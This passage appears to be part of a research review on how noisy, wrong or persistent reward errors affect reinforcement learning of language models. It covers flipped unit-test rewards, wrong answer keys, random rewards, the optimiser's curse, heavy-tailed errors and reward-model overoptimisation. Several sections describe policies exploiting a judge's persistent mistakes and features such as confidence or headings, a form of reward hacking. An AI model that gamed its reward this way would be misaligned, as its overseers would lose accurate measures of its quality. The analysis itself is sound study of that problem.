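Plesner and colleagues did most of their work with Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They trained it on 374 short Python exercises from the MBPP dataset, using standard GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. Each exercise has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests that the program passes. A response without a code block gets a reward of −0.25. The noise affected only the test results used in training, and the evaluation ran the real tests on 90 other exercises.

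In the largest set of runs, the code inverted every test result for all 16 rollouts of a prompt with probability p, and it drew again each time the prompt came up. The scores below average two late evaluations, at steps 239 and 259:

| Share of groups inverted | Runs | Mean score | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
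| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The model scored 0.487 before training. The loss stayed under one point at every tested rate up to 20%, but the intervals are wide enough that the loss at 20% could be almost three points. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs, since every run used the same 90 exercises.

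A stricter measure counts a program as correct only if it passes all three tests. At their best checkpoints, the models solved 81.4% of the exercises on the first attempt after clean training, 81.0% with 30% noise and 75.6% with 40%. With 16 attempts per exercise, the 40% runs solved 89.4%, the same as the clean runs, so heavy noise made the models less reliable on a single attempt without reducing how many exercises they could solve given several.

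### Why inverting a whole group does little harm

Inverting a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r and, as noted earlier, reverses every advantage. The reversal is exact even in standard GRPO, because the rewards stay equally far from their mean and so keep the same standard deviation. Averaging over the chance of an inversion gives

E[A′ᵢ] = (1 − p) · Aᵢ + p · (−Aᵢ) = (1 − 2p) · Aᵢ

The multiplier is 0.6 at p = 0.2, 0.4 at p = 0.3, 0.2 at p = 0.4 and zero at p = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation does not turn the noise into bias here, though it can in other cases.

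If the noise only slowed training in proportion to this multiplier, 250 steps at 30% noise would match 100 clean steps, and 250 steps at 40% would match 50. The losses of 2.0 and 8.4 points would then mean clean training makes most of its progress early. That is plausible, and some runs were still improving after step 259. Plesner and colleagues say their curves don't show where training would settle.

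The proportion is only rough, partly because the optimiser, Adam, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, so a weaker average gradient need not produce an equally smaller step. The format penalty matters more, because the noise doesn't affect it. A response with a code block scores at least 0 whether or not its test results are inverted, which is always better than the −0.25 for leaving the block out. Early responses often ran out of tokens before they reached any code. Part of the rise from 0.487 to almost 0.9 must therefore come from learning to finish an answer, but Plesner and colleagues can't tell how much from their records.

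### Noise that differs between rollouts

Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of flipping results, all at a rate of 10%. They ran the comparison on Qwen3 8B and on GLM4 9B, an open model from another developer:

| What one flip inverts | Qwen3 8B, best | Qwen3 8B, final | GLM4 9B, best | GLM4 9B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| All tests, whole group | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
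| One test, whole group | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.869 |
| All tests, one rollout | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| One test, one rollout | 0.854 | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.864 |

Flips shared by the group lowered the best score by at most 1.4 points, while independent flips lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6. The average reward of a response is p + (1 − 2p) · r in all four cases, so the difference must come from how the errors within a group are correlated.

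When all 16 programs in a group are right, inverting the whole group's verdicts gives them all 0, and inverting one test for everyone takes a third of a point from each. Either way the rewards stay equal, so the group rightly contributes nothing to the update. If the code instead flips each program's verdict independently, all 16 verdicts stay correct only 19% of the time. In the other 81% of such groups, the rewards differ even though the programs are all correct. When a single program's verdict is flipped, standard GRPO gives that program an advantage of −3.87. Flipping single tests independently creates 48 chances for an error, and only 0.6% of these groups have none.

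Like the noise in *ReDit*, these false differences average out but make the updates more random. The randomness grows as the policy improves and more of its groups contain only correct answers.

Independent flips also weaken the real differences because they raise the standard deviation. In the earlier calculation, 10% flips halved a prompt's weight at 5% accuracy, and by symmetry they do the same at 95%. Inverting whole groups leaves 80% of the weight at any accuracy.

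This account fits the overall pattern, but the evidence behind it is thin. Most of the noisy results for GLM4 come from a single run, and the independent results for Qwen3 come from two. Another experiment in the paper suggests how much scores can vary by chance. It set separate rates for false negatives and false positives, but made only one random decision of each kind per group. If exactly one of the two errors occurred, all the rewards in the group became equal and gave no signal about correctness. If both occurred, the rewards were inverted. Exchanging the two rates therefore makes practically no difference to the training signal. The best score was still 0.886 with 15% false negatives and 50% false positives, and 0.860 with the rates exchanged, so a gap of two or three points between single runs can easily be due to chance.

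Independent flips also hurt in mathematics. In *VIMPO*, Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base while flipping the verdict on each rollout with probability 25%. After 200 steps, the average score on four benchmarks had risen from 21.1% to 32.2% with GRPO and to 35.9% with their own method, VIMPO. VIMPO trains the policy so that the total change in a response's log-probability, relative to the reference model, tracks its reward minus the group mean. This update is linear in the reward and does not divide by the standard deviation, which may have helped. But each result comes from one run, and VIMPO also led with clean rewards after full training, by 39.5% to 37.4%, so it is unclear how much of its lead reflects resistance to noise.

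### Judge models in place of the tests

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a judge model that reads a program and predicts whether each test would pass. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the policy's best score on the real tests was 0.871, compared with 0.900 after clean training. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the policy's score on the real tests peaked at 0.704 at step 39 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

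The smaller judge was not obviously less accurate than some of the random noise that did little harm, but it lowered the best score by almost 20 points, whereas inverting 30% of groups lowered it by 2. The judge's F1 score, which combines recall (the share of passing tests that it accepts) with precision (the share of its acceptances that are correct), stayed between about 0.72 and 0.85. Verdicts that flip at random 30% of the time would have an F1 of 0.77 if 70% of the tests passed. The judges ran at temperature 0, so a program that misled the judge once would probably mislead it again.

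The comparison can't isolate the effect of persistence, though persistence is a natural explanation. There was only one run per judge, and the judges differ in how often they err as well as in what they get wrong. Both had recall above 90%, and the smaller one had lower precision. But precision depends on how many of the policy's programs are correct, so a failing policy lowers its judge's precision, and an imprecise judge also harms the policy. Each judge scored only the programs of the policy it was training. Having both judges score the same programs would separate judge quality from policy quality.

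### Wrong answer keys

Even a flawless checker gives wrong rewards if its answer key is wrong. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys that were supposed to be entirely wrong, taken from the model's own incorrect answers. According to Zhu and Kang, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still came within 5% of its accuracy when trained with correct keys.

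Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these "wrong" answers by hand and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, software had failed to recognise an equivalent form of the answer. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and used a symbolic checker and GPT-5 to look for matches. They refined GPT-5's instructions until a manual check of 100 verdicts found no mistakes. This process removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. If the true rate of right answers were 16.4%, only about one in a hundred samples of 20 would contain 8 or more, so some right answers may have survived the cleaning.

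With the cleaned set of wrong answer keys, the same model ended 9.0 points below clean training on MATH-500, 10.0 below on the AIME competition and 8.5 below on the AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. Random whole numbers used as keys were worse still, and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its scores before training.

These results show that wrong keys do harm, but they are less convincing as an explanation of the earlier finding. When Zhu and Kang varied the share of wrong keys, the average loss rose from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. If the loss rises roughly evenly in between, having 16% of the keys right would reduce it by about 1.5 points, less than half of the difference between a loss of 5 points and one of 9. A run on the uncleaned keys with the same settings would have measured the effect directly, but the comparison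 doesn't include one.

The model also matched the wrong keys easily. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, because the wrong keys were mistakes it already tended to make. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". When the model had several attempts at each problem, its success rate was up to 6.1 percentage points lower than before training. The range of problems it could solve had therefore shrunk, which did not happen to the programming model at 40% noise.

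Existing remedies didn't help. With half the answer keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to standard GRPO, including Dr. GRPO and Cai and colleagues' forward correction. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training, and none beat standard GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark. The forward correction was given the true noise rate, but a single rate can't describe a wrong key, which always accepts one particular wrong answer and always rejects the right one.

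### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang tested the effect of human errors using BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries that should answer them. They reviewed 600 examples, with a second person checking every correction the first proposed, and changed 372 of the examples (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions, and tested them on questions that another group had corrected.

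The corrected data raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. Using the forward correction on the original data brought no consistent improvement and left the models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on the corrected data. This experiment is more persuasive than the one in mathematics because the errors arose naturally and the result held for all five models. However, the share of wrong rewards was probably below 62%, because the reward depends on whether two queries return the same results, and a faulty query sometimes returns the right ones.

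### Does it matter that the errors repeat?

Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors whenever an exercise came up, so the errors could cancel over time, whereas a wrong key rewards the same wrong answer at every visit. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers along these lines, contrasting random flips with wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes. A comparison by noise rate shows that repetition alone can't be the explanation:

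| Share corrupted | Loss with inverted groups, redrawn | Loss with wrong keys, fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 53.5 points | roughly 3 to 7 points |
| 100% | not tested | 9.8 points |

At 10%, the two losses were too close to tell apart. At 50%, the redrawn errors did far more damage, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

Inverted rewards and wrong answer keys affect training differently. Inverting a group's rewards means rewarding every wrong answer and punishing every right one, so when half the groups are inverted, their effects cancel out those of the other half. A wrong key rewards only one wrong answer. If the policy rarely gives that answer, its rollouts for the problem usually all score zero and provide no training signal, while problems with correct keys still provide their full signal. An experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite fits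 this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards inverted for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise, but it learned nothing when 50% were inverted.

The number of times a policy sees each problem also matters. In 260 steps with 48 prompts each, Plesner and colleagues' policy saw every exercise about 33 times, which gave redrawn errors time to average out. Zhu and Kang's mathematics model saw each problem only three times, so it made much less difference whether the error on any one problem repeated. The type of mistake did persist, because the keys came from the model's own errors. A misconception that affected many problems could therefore earn a reward on all of them.

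Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguished wrong labels that a model can produce from those it can't. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems, some with wrong labels that the model would practically never output. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 44.5% when 10% of the problems had such labels, but only to 36.1% when half did. The model almost never earns a reward on these problems, so the eight-point shortfall presumably reflects the loss of useful problems. Some of the damage in other studies of wrong answer keys may have the same cause.

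Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy on mislabelled problems at first rose about as fast as on correctly labelled ones, and fell behind only later. They attribute the early rise to shared parameters, since what the model learns from a correct label also helps it on other problems. Their remedy uses this early phase to correct labels. The code replaces a label with the policy's most common answer once that answer has usually been the most common one and its share of the rollouts has been growing. With half the labels wrong, this raised accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9%. A correction can evidently work if it repairs individual labels instead of reweighting all rewards by an overall error rate.

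Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested the kind of persistent errors that should do the most harm. They permanently replaced some of the answer keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With 30% wrong keys, most models ended close to their clean results. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but Llama models in the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph problems, deteriorated at 50%. Depending on the model and the subject, repeated errors can therefore be about as harmless as non-repeating ones at 30%.

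The difference between models seems to come from what they learned before reinforcement learning. Llama's training reward in mathematics rose almost identically whatever share of the answer keys was wrong, which suggests that it was memorising them. Rahman and colleagues then trained a Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by solutions that showed the reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improved the model even when 70% of the keys were wrong.

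Several differences between the experiments could therefore explain why Plesner and colleagues and Zhu and Kang got different results. Plesner and colleagues studied programs with partial credit, while Zhu and Kang studied exact answers in mathematics and database queries. Zhu and Kang's mathematics runs also used a model with extra mathematical pre-training and a learning rate five times higher, and their main result comes from 100% noise instead of 20%. Neither paper tried choosing the inverted groups once and keeping them fixed, which would have isolated the effect of repetition.

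*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) controlled the pattern of errors on a simple task. Some patterns delayed learning, some stalled it, and others made it collapse. Neither the overall error rate nor Youden's index predicted which of these would happen.

### Rewards that carry no information

Some models improve even when rewards are assigned at random. In *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release.

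In the plain policy gradient, a random reward should have no effect on average, because it doesn't depend on the response and so averages out as a baseline does. The gains must come from another part of the training, from the starting model, or from chance.

One possible explanation is clipping, which limits how far updates can move a token's probability. GRPO and PPO use it because they often reuse the same rollouts for several updates. With a typical setting, the objective stops improving once a token's probability rises above 1.2 times its original value or falls below 0.8 times. Plesner and colleagues show that if a coin toss sets a token's advantage to +1 or −1, the two cases cancel while the probability stays within these limits. Outside them, the average objective falls as the probability moves further away, which pulls the probability back.

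This pull affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never exceed the upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. It can cross only the lower limit, so clipping can only push its probability up. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, so clipping can also push its probability down. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) calls this upper-clipping bias. *Spurious Rewards* suggested that it reinforces Qwen's tendency to reason in the style of code, which works well on these problems.

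One alternative to the clipping explanation is that random rewards might bring out memorised answers, since Qwen may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* offers another explanation. It argues that the clipping bias is too small to matter, and that stronger models benefit because fewer of their random rewards go to wrong answers.

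In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to test the starting model. They trained versions of OLMo-2 7B, saved at different points of its pre-training, on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorised. An early version barely improved, even with correct rewards. By the end of the main phase of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. Random rewards alone added 26.8 points soon after the start of the next phase, which used more carefully selected data.

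The eight runs in that last average varied widely. Four reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, and they account for the gain. Across twelve versions from this later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

Mao and colleagues then gave two neighbouring versions exactly the same rollouts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination:

| Source of the rollouts | Version trained | Accuracy before | Best run | Average gain in points |
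|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 |

The later version gained more from either set of rollouts. Both versions learned from the same answers, so its advantage must depend on what the model can already do, not on having fewer wrong answers rewarded by chance. But the best runs are a poor guide to the typical effect. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, while the other fifteen gained less than half a point on average. Picking the best run also requires the correct answers, so it brings back the information that random rewards leave out.

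Another experiment replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. Accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the instruction to solve a mathematics problem was kept, but never rose above 23% without it. Since there were no problems to learn from, the training evidently brought out a general way of tackling them. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be superficial, such as producing answers more reliably. Supervised training on solutions with the numbers masked worked best at similar stages, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on clipping.

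These results mean that an improvement under a noisy reward shows learning from that reward only if it is larger than the improvement from a reward with no information about correctness. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys didn't produce a larger improvement, since rewarding the answer format alone worked at least as well. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the runs with 50% inversion can serve as the comparison, because their test results gave no information about correctness but the format penalty still applied. Those runs averaged 0.599 at their best and 0.355 late in training, so the 0.870 reached with 30% inversion reflects learning from the tests.

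## Why does training seek out errors that persist?

When Plesner and colleagues inverted the test results for a fifth of the groups, their policy lost less than a point, but when they used a small judge model running at temperature 0, it lost almost 20. Training makes high-scoring responses more probable, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. The policy gains no lasting advantage from an overestimate that disappears at the next scoring, but if the overestimate recurs on similar responses, they are rewarded every time and the policy drifts towards the scorer's mistakes.

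### The optimiser's curse

Picking the option with the highest estimate favours overestimates, even when every estimate is correct on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, the formal comparison of options under uncertainty. In the simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

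The disappointment shrinks, but only slowly, as the options differ more in value and the highest estimate more often belongs to the best one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives a disappointment of 0.54 when the true values lie 1 apart, replacing the original article's 0.22. At that spacing, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. The disappointment grows with the number of options. The highest estimate averages about 2.0 with 30 equally good options and about 3.2 with 1,000.

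Now let a policy write 16 responses whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1, and let the scorer's errors have the same standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.5 above it. A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the part of this lead that is real:

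true lead = lead in score · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The two variances are equal here, so the winner's true score is only about 1.25 above the mean, and the other 1.25 is error. With perfect scoring, the winner would have been 1.77 above the mean.

If the error is resampled, scoring the winner again gives 1.25 on average, which reveals the overestimate. Averaging four scores per response before choosing would raise the winner's true quality to 1.58. If the error is persistent, every new score is 2.5 again, so averaging can't raise the winner's true quality above 1.25.

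Both kinds of error affect a single choice, but training makes many small choices and scores new rollouts each time, so only the persistent error keeps pushing the policy in the same direction.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the example, this halves every lead, which corrects the forecast from 2.5 to 1.25 but leaves the same response in first place. Shrinking changes the choice only when some scores are less certain than others, and the pessimistic rewards in the next section rely on these differences in certainty.

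### How a KL penalty treats uncertain responses

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy weights each response by exp(r/β) relative to the reference model. Let the computed reward be q + e, where the error e comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, and stays fixed for that response. If the policy can learn these errors, a response's expected weight before normalisation is

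E[ exp((q + e) / β) ] = exp(q / β) · exp(s² / (2β²))

The last factor is above 1 because the exponential is convex. When β is 0.25, an overestimate of 0.25 multiplies a response's weight by 2.7 and an equal underestimate divides it by 2.7, so the average multiplier is 1.5. Averaged over the normal distribution with s = 0.5, the factor is e², or about 7.4.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) gives the general form, in which an uncertain reward has the same effect as a fixed reward of β · log E[exp(r/β)]. This is never below the mean of r, and if the errors are normal, it exceeds the mean by s²/(2β), or 0.5 in the example.

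Suppose two large families of responses are equally good and equally common under the reference model. The scorer scores the familiar family exactly and the unfamiliar one with noise of s = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the unfamiliar family ends up with 88% of the probability. Even if its responses were truly worse by 0.4, it would get 60%.

These shares describe whole families of responses. A single unfamiliar response is as likely to lose from its error as to gain, but the family gains because of its overrated members. Among the unfamiliar responses that the optimal policy produces, the average error is s²/β, which is 1.0 here, or two standard deviations. About one unfamiliar response in 44 has an error at least that large, so training can find some. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the formula would put the average error at 12.5 standard deviations, and fewer than one response in 10³⁵ has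 an error that large. The policy would then concentrate on the most overrated responses it could reach, and the formula would greatly exaggerate their gain.

Resampled noise earns no such bonus, because it averages out before the exponential applies.

### Errors that follow features

The policy cannot learn the error of each response individually, although the calculation assumes it can. If a policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.7, it produces that exact response about once in 10³¹ attempts. An error that depends on the exact wording therefore affects one rollout and never recurs, so it acts much like resampled noise in training, even if the scorer is deterministic. The damaging errors depend on a feature that many responses share, such as length, tone or layout, because the updates from all those responses add up.

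An identity in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a study of why trained models agree too readily with their users, makes this exact. Let g be 1 for responses with some feature and 0 for the rest. The optimal policy changes the feature's frequency by

Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / E[ exp(r/β) ]

where the covariance and the average are taken over the reference model's responses. Say that 30% of those responses sound confident, that confidence has nothing to do with quality, and that a judge adds 0.2 for it. At β = 0.1, the share of confident responses rises to 76%. If the judge's errors were just as large but unrelated to confidence, the covariance would be zero and the share would stay at 30%.

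At temperature 0 a judge gives the same text the same score, but it may score the same answer differently when it is reworded. Some of its fixed error therefore averages out over rollouts, but the part that depends on features the rollouts share does not. The earlier example, in which temperature 0 turned a difference of 0.1 between two responses into a full point, is mostly harmless if the direction of the rounding varies from text to text. But if the judge leans slightly towards an 8 for answers with headings and towards a 7 for answers without them, temperature 0 turns that lean into a one-point bonus for headings, which the policy can easily learn to collect.

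A developer can measure the wording-dependent part of the error by having the judge score several paraphrases of each response. The feature-dependent part is harder to find because paraphrases with the same tone and layout share it.

A stored score repeats the same error only when the text is identical, so stored scores matter most once a policy repeats itself. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, who reused stored scores, report that training for 200 steps on selected data went well but that 1,000 steps on the full dataset ended in mode collapse, in which a policy produces nearly the same output every time. They attribute the collapse to accumulated drift without a KL penalty, and their results give no evidence that stored scores contributed. But a collapsed policy would keep receiving the same stored errors. If 16 equally good slides kept recurring and each had one stored score whose error had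 a standard deviation of 0.10, the top score would be about 0.18 too high on average. That slide would win every comparison, whereas with fresh scores each slide would win half the time. The training groups had only two rollouts, so standard GRPO would give the winner an advantage of +1 however small its lead.

### Errors with heavy tails

The figures so far are for normally distributed errors, in which extreme values are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty gives no protection when errors are heavy-tailed, because for any heavy-tailed reward distribution, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

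Kwa and colleagues construct a policy that occasionally produces extremely overrated responses and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Suppose the reference model's probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, so that rewards above 100 occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces such rewards 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 1.5 at a KL divergence of 0.08. A policy that produces rewards above 10,000 once in 10,000 responses achieves the same gain at a divergence of 0.002. If rewards were normally distributed, raising the average by one standard deviation would require a divergence of at least 0.5. If the extreme rewards are errors, the policy's true quality hardly changes, since nearly all its responses are ordinary. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once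 it becomes a target.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but whether training reaches one depends on how training proceeds. The result also requires rewards that can become very large. A verdict of 0 or 1, or a judge's score out of 10, has no heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the reward prevents the problem, but that a bound can itself distort the goal, as it would for a stock-trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead replaces the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which limits the influence of extreme rewards. It proves that the reward then can't grow without bound at a fixed divergence.

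Light-tailed errors are less dangerous if they are also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors, and no upper limit on quality, the optimal policy's true quality grows without bound as β falls to zero. One of their examples shows why independence is essential. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer is exact except for responses within 1 of the mean, whose scores get a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 8 requires either a quality of 8, which practically never occurs, or an ordinary response with an error of at least 7, which is 3.5 standard deviations. Selecting for very high scores therefore returns ordinary responses, whose average quality can't rise above 1, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

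Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored about 1.9 above the average, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, for a gain of about 0.02 in average reward. The catastrophic strategy therefore doesn't seem possible with these models, although the search could cover only a tiny fraction of all 133-token sequences. Errors that depend on quality are the more likely problem, and Kwa and colleagues use them to explain why training against ordinary reward models still goes wrong.

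### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

A persistent error affects training only if it changes which responses gain probability. Shang and colleagues use this to sort errors by their effect on the true reward. In their simplest setting, where responses share no features, each response has a logit, the number that the softmax function turns into a probability, and training changes it at the rate

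π(y) · ( r(y) − V )

where V is the policy's current average reward. A response gains a lot only if it is already fairly probable and also scores above average. The classification follows from these two conditions:

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can end up producing the bad response |
| A bad response scores above average but below the best one, and starts out more probable than it | Harmful: progress can stall |
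| A response gets a wrong score that is still below the initial average | Usually benign: it loses probability anyway |
| The initial policy hardly ever produces the wrongly scored response | Benign: it barely affects the update |
| A mediocre response scores low, and starts out more probable than the best one | Beneficial: progress can be faster |

The last row rests on the paper's main theorem, which concerns mediocre outputs. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 1%, while a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%. Many bad responses with a reward of −1 share the remaining 79%. The average reward is −0.62, so the mediocre response's logit grows at 0.20 · 1.42 = 0.284 and the best one's at 0.01 · 1.62 = 0.016. Since probabilities must add up to one, the best response becomes less probable. Once the policy produces almost nothing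 but the mediocre response, the average reward is close to 0.8, the gradient nearly vanishes, and the policy takes very long to move away from that response. If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average starts at −0.98, and only the best response's logit grows.

According to the theorem, training with exact rewards can take arbitrarily longer to succeed than training with this wrong reward, provided the best response is rare enough at the start. Here a persistent error improves the outcome. The optimiser's curse alone would not suggest this, because it concerns which responses score highest, not how training reaches them.

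The result is limited to a softmax policy over fixed features, trained with exact gradients on a single prompt. The theorem also assumes that the best and mediocre responses have nothing in common. When their features are similar, learning the mediocre response can help the policy learn the best one, and Shang and colleagues show that the delay then need not occur. A language model's good and mediocre answers usually have a lot in common. The guarantee for improbable responses covers only initial probabilities below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so a rare but overrated response that is harmless in a short run can be harmful in a long one.

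To test the classification, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, and used a separate reward model as the true reward. Researchers usually rate a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred response highest. Their modified version does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. It was usually better than plain accuracy at predicting which reward models would improve the policy most, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help, so the fourth row of the table may matter little in practice.

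A second experiment is more directly relevant to mediocre outputs. Qwen3-1.7B had to follow two instructions at once, under one of two reward schemes. One gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. In some other cases, partial credit taught both instructions and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

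### Overoptimisation of reward models

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how persistent errors affect language models. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised policies against those models. Labelling and scoring were both deterministic, so all the error was persistent.

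The smaller model's score kept rising during optimisation, while the true reward rose at first and then fell. This is reward overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true reward followed

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)
best of n samples: d · (a − b · d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. For the second method, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which moves the peak to a larger d. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but did not raise the true reward attainable at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

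Independent normal errors can't cause this fall. In the example with 16 responses, half of any lead in score was real, so a higher score always meant higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to features that stop indicating quality outside the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after extra length stops helping.

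The problem also affects methods without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), policies trained directly on preference data followed nearly the same curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation.

How much more data helps was unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a rule for it. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the attainable gain in true reward grows in proportion to

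√( min( log M, K ) )

In one theoretical model, the rewards are independent normal variables and the policy has to pick a good one using a limited number of comparisons, M. A policy that moves further than about log M from the reference model gains nothing more and risks overoptimisation. Extra data raises the maximum gain slowly, in proportion to √(log M), which increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

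Experiments with a true reward model of 70 billion parameters and learned ones of 0.6 to 4 billion fit the rule well. For the smallest model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, but log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. The growth kept roughly the same shape in a set of runs with noisy labels, which were drawn once and then kept, and 33.6% of which differed from the exact ones. These label errors are independent of one another, so a reward model can partly average them out across comparisons, as a policy averages out resampled noise.

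### Judges that reason before scoring

Reward models like Gao and colleagues' give a score without written reasoning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. The open model gpt-oss-120b acted as the true judge and labelled the training data for smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The study then used GRPO to train three language models against the smaller judges.

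Every judge that scored without reasoning led to overoptimisation. Most of the policies reached the judge's top score of 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. A judge that does not reason returns the same average for the same text every time, so the rewards these policies exploited had practically no resampled noise.

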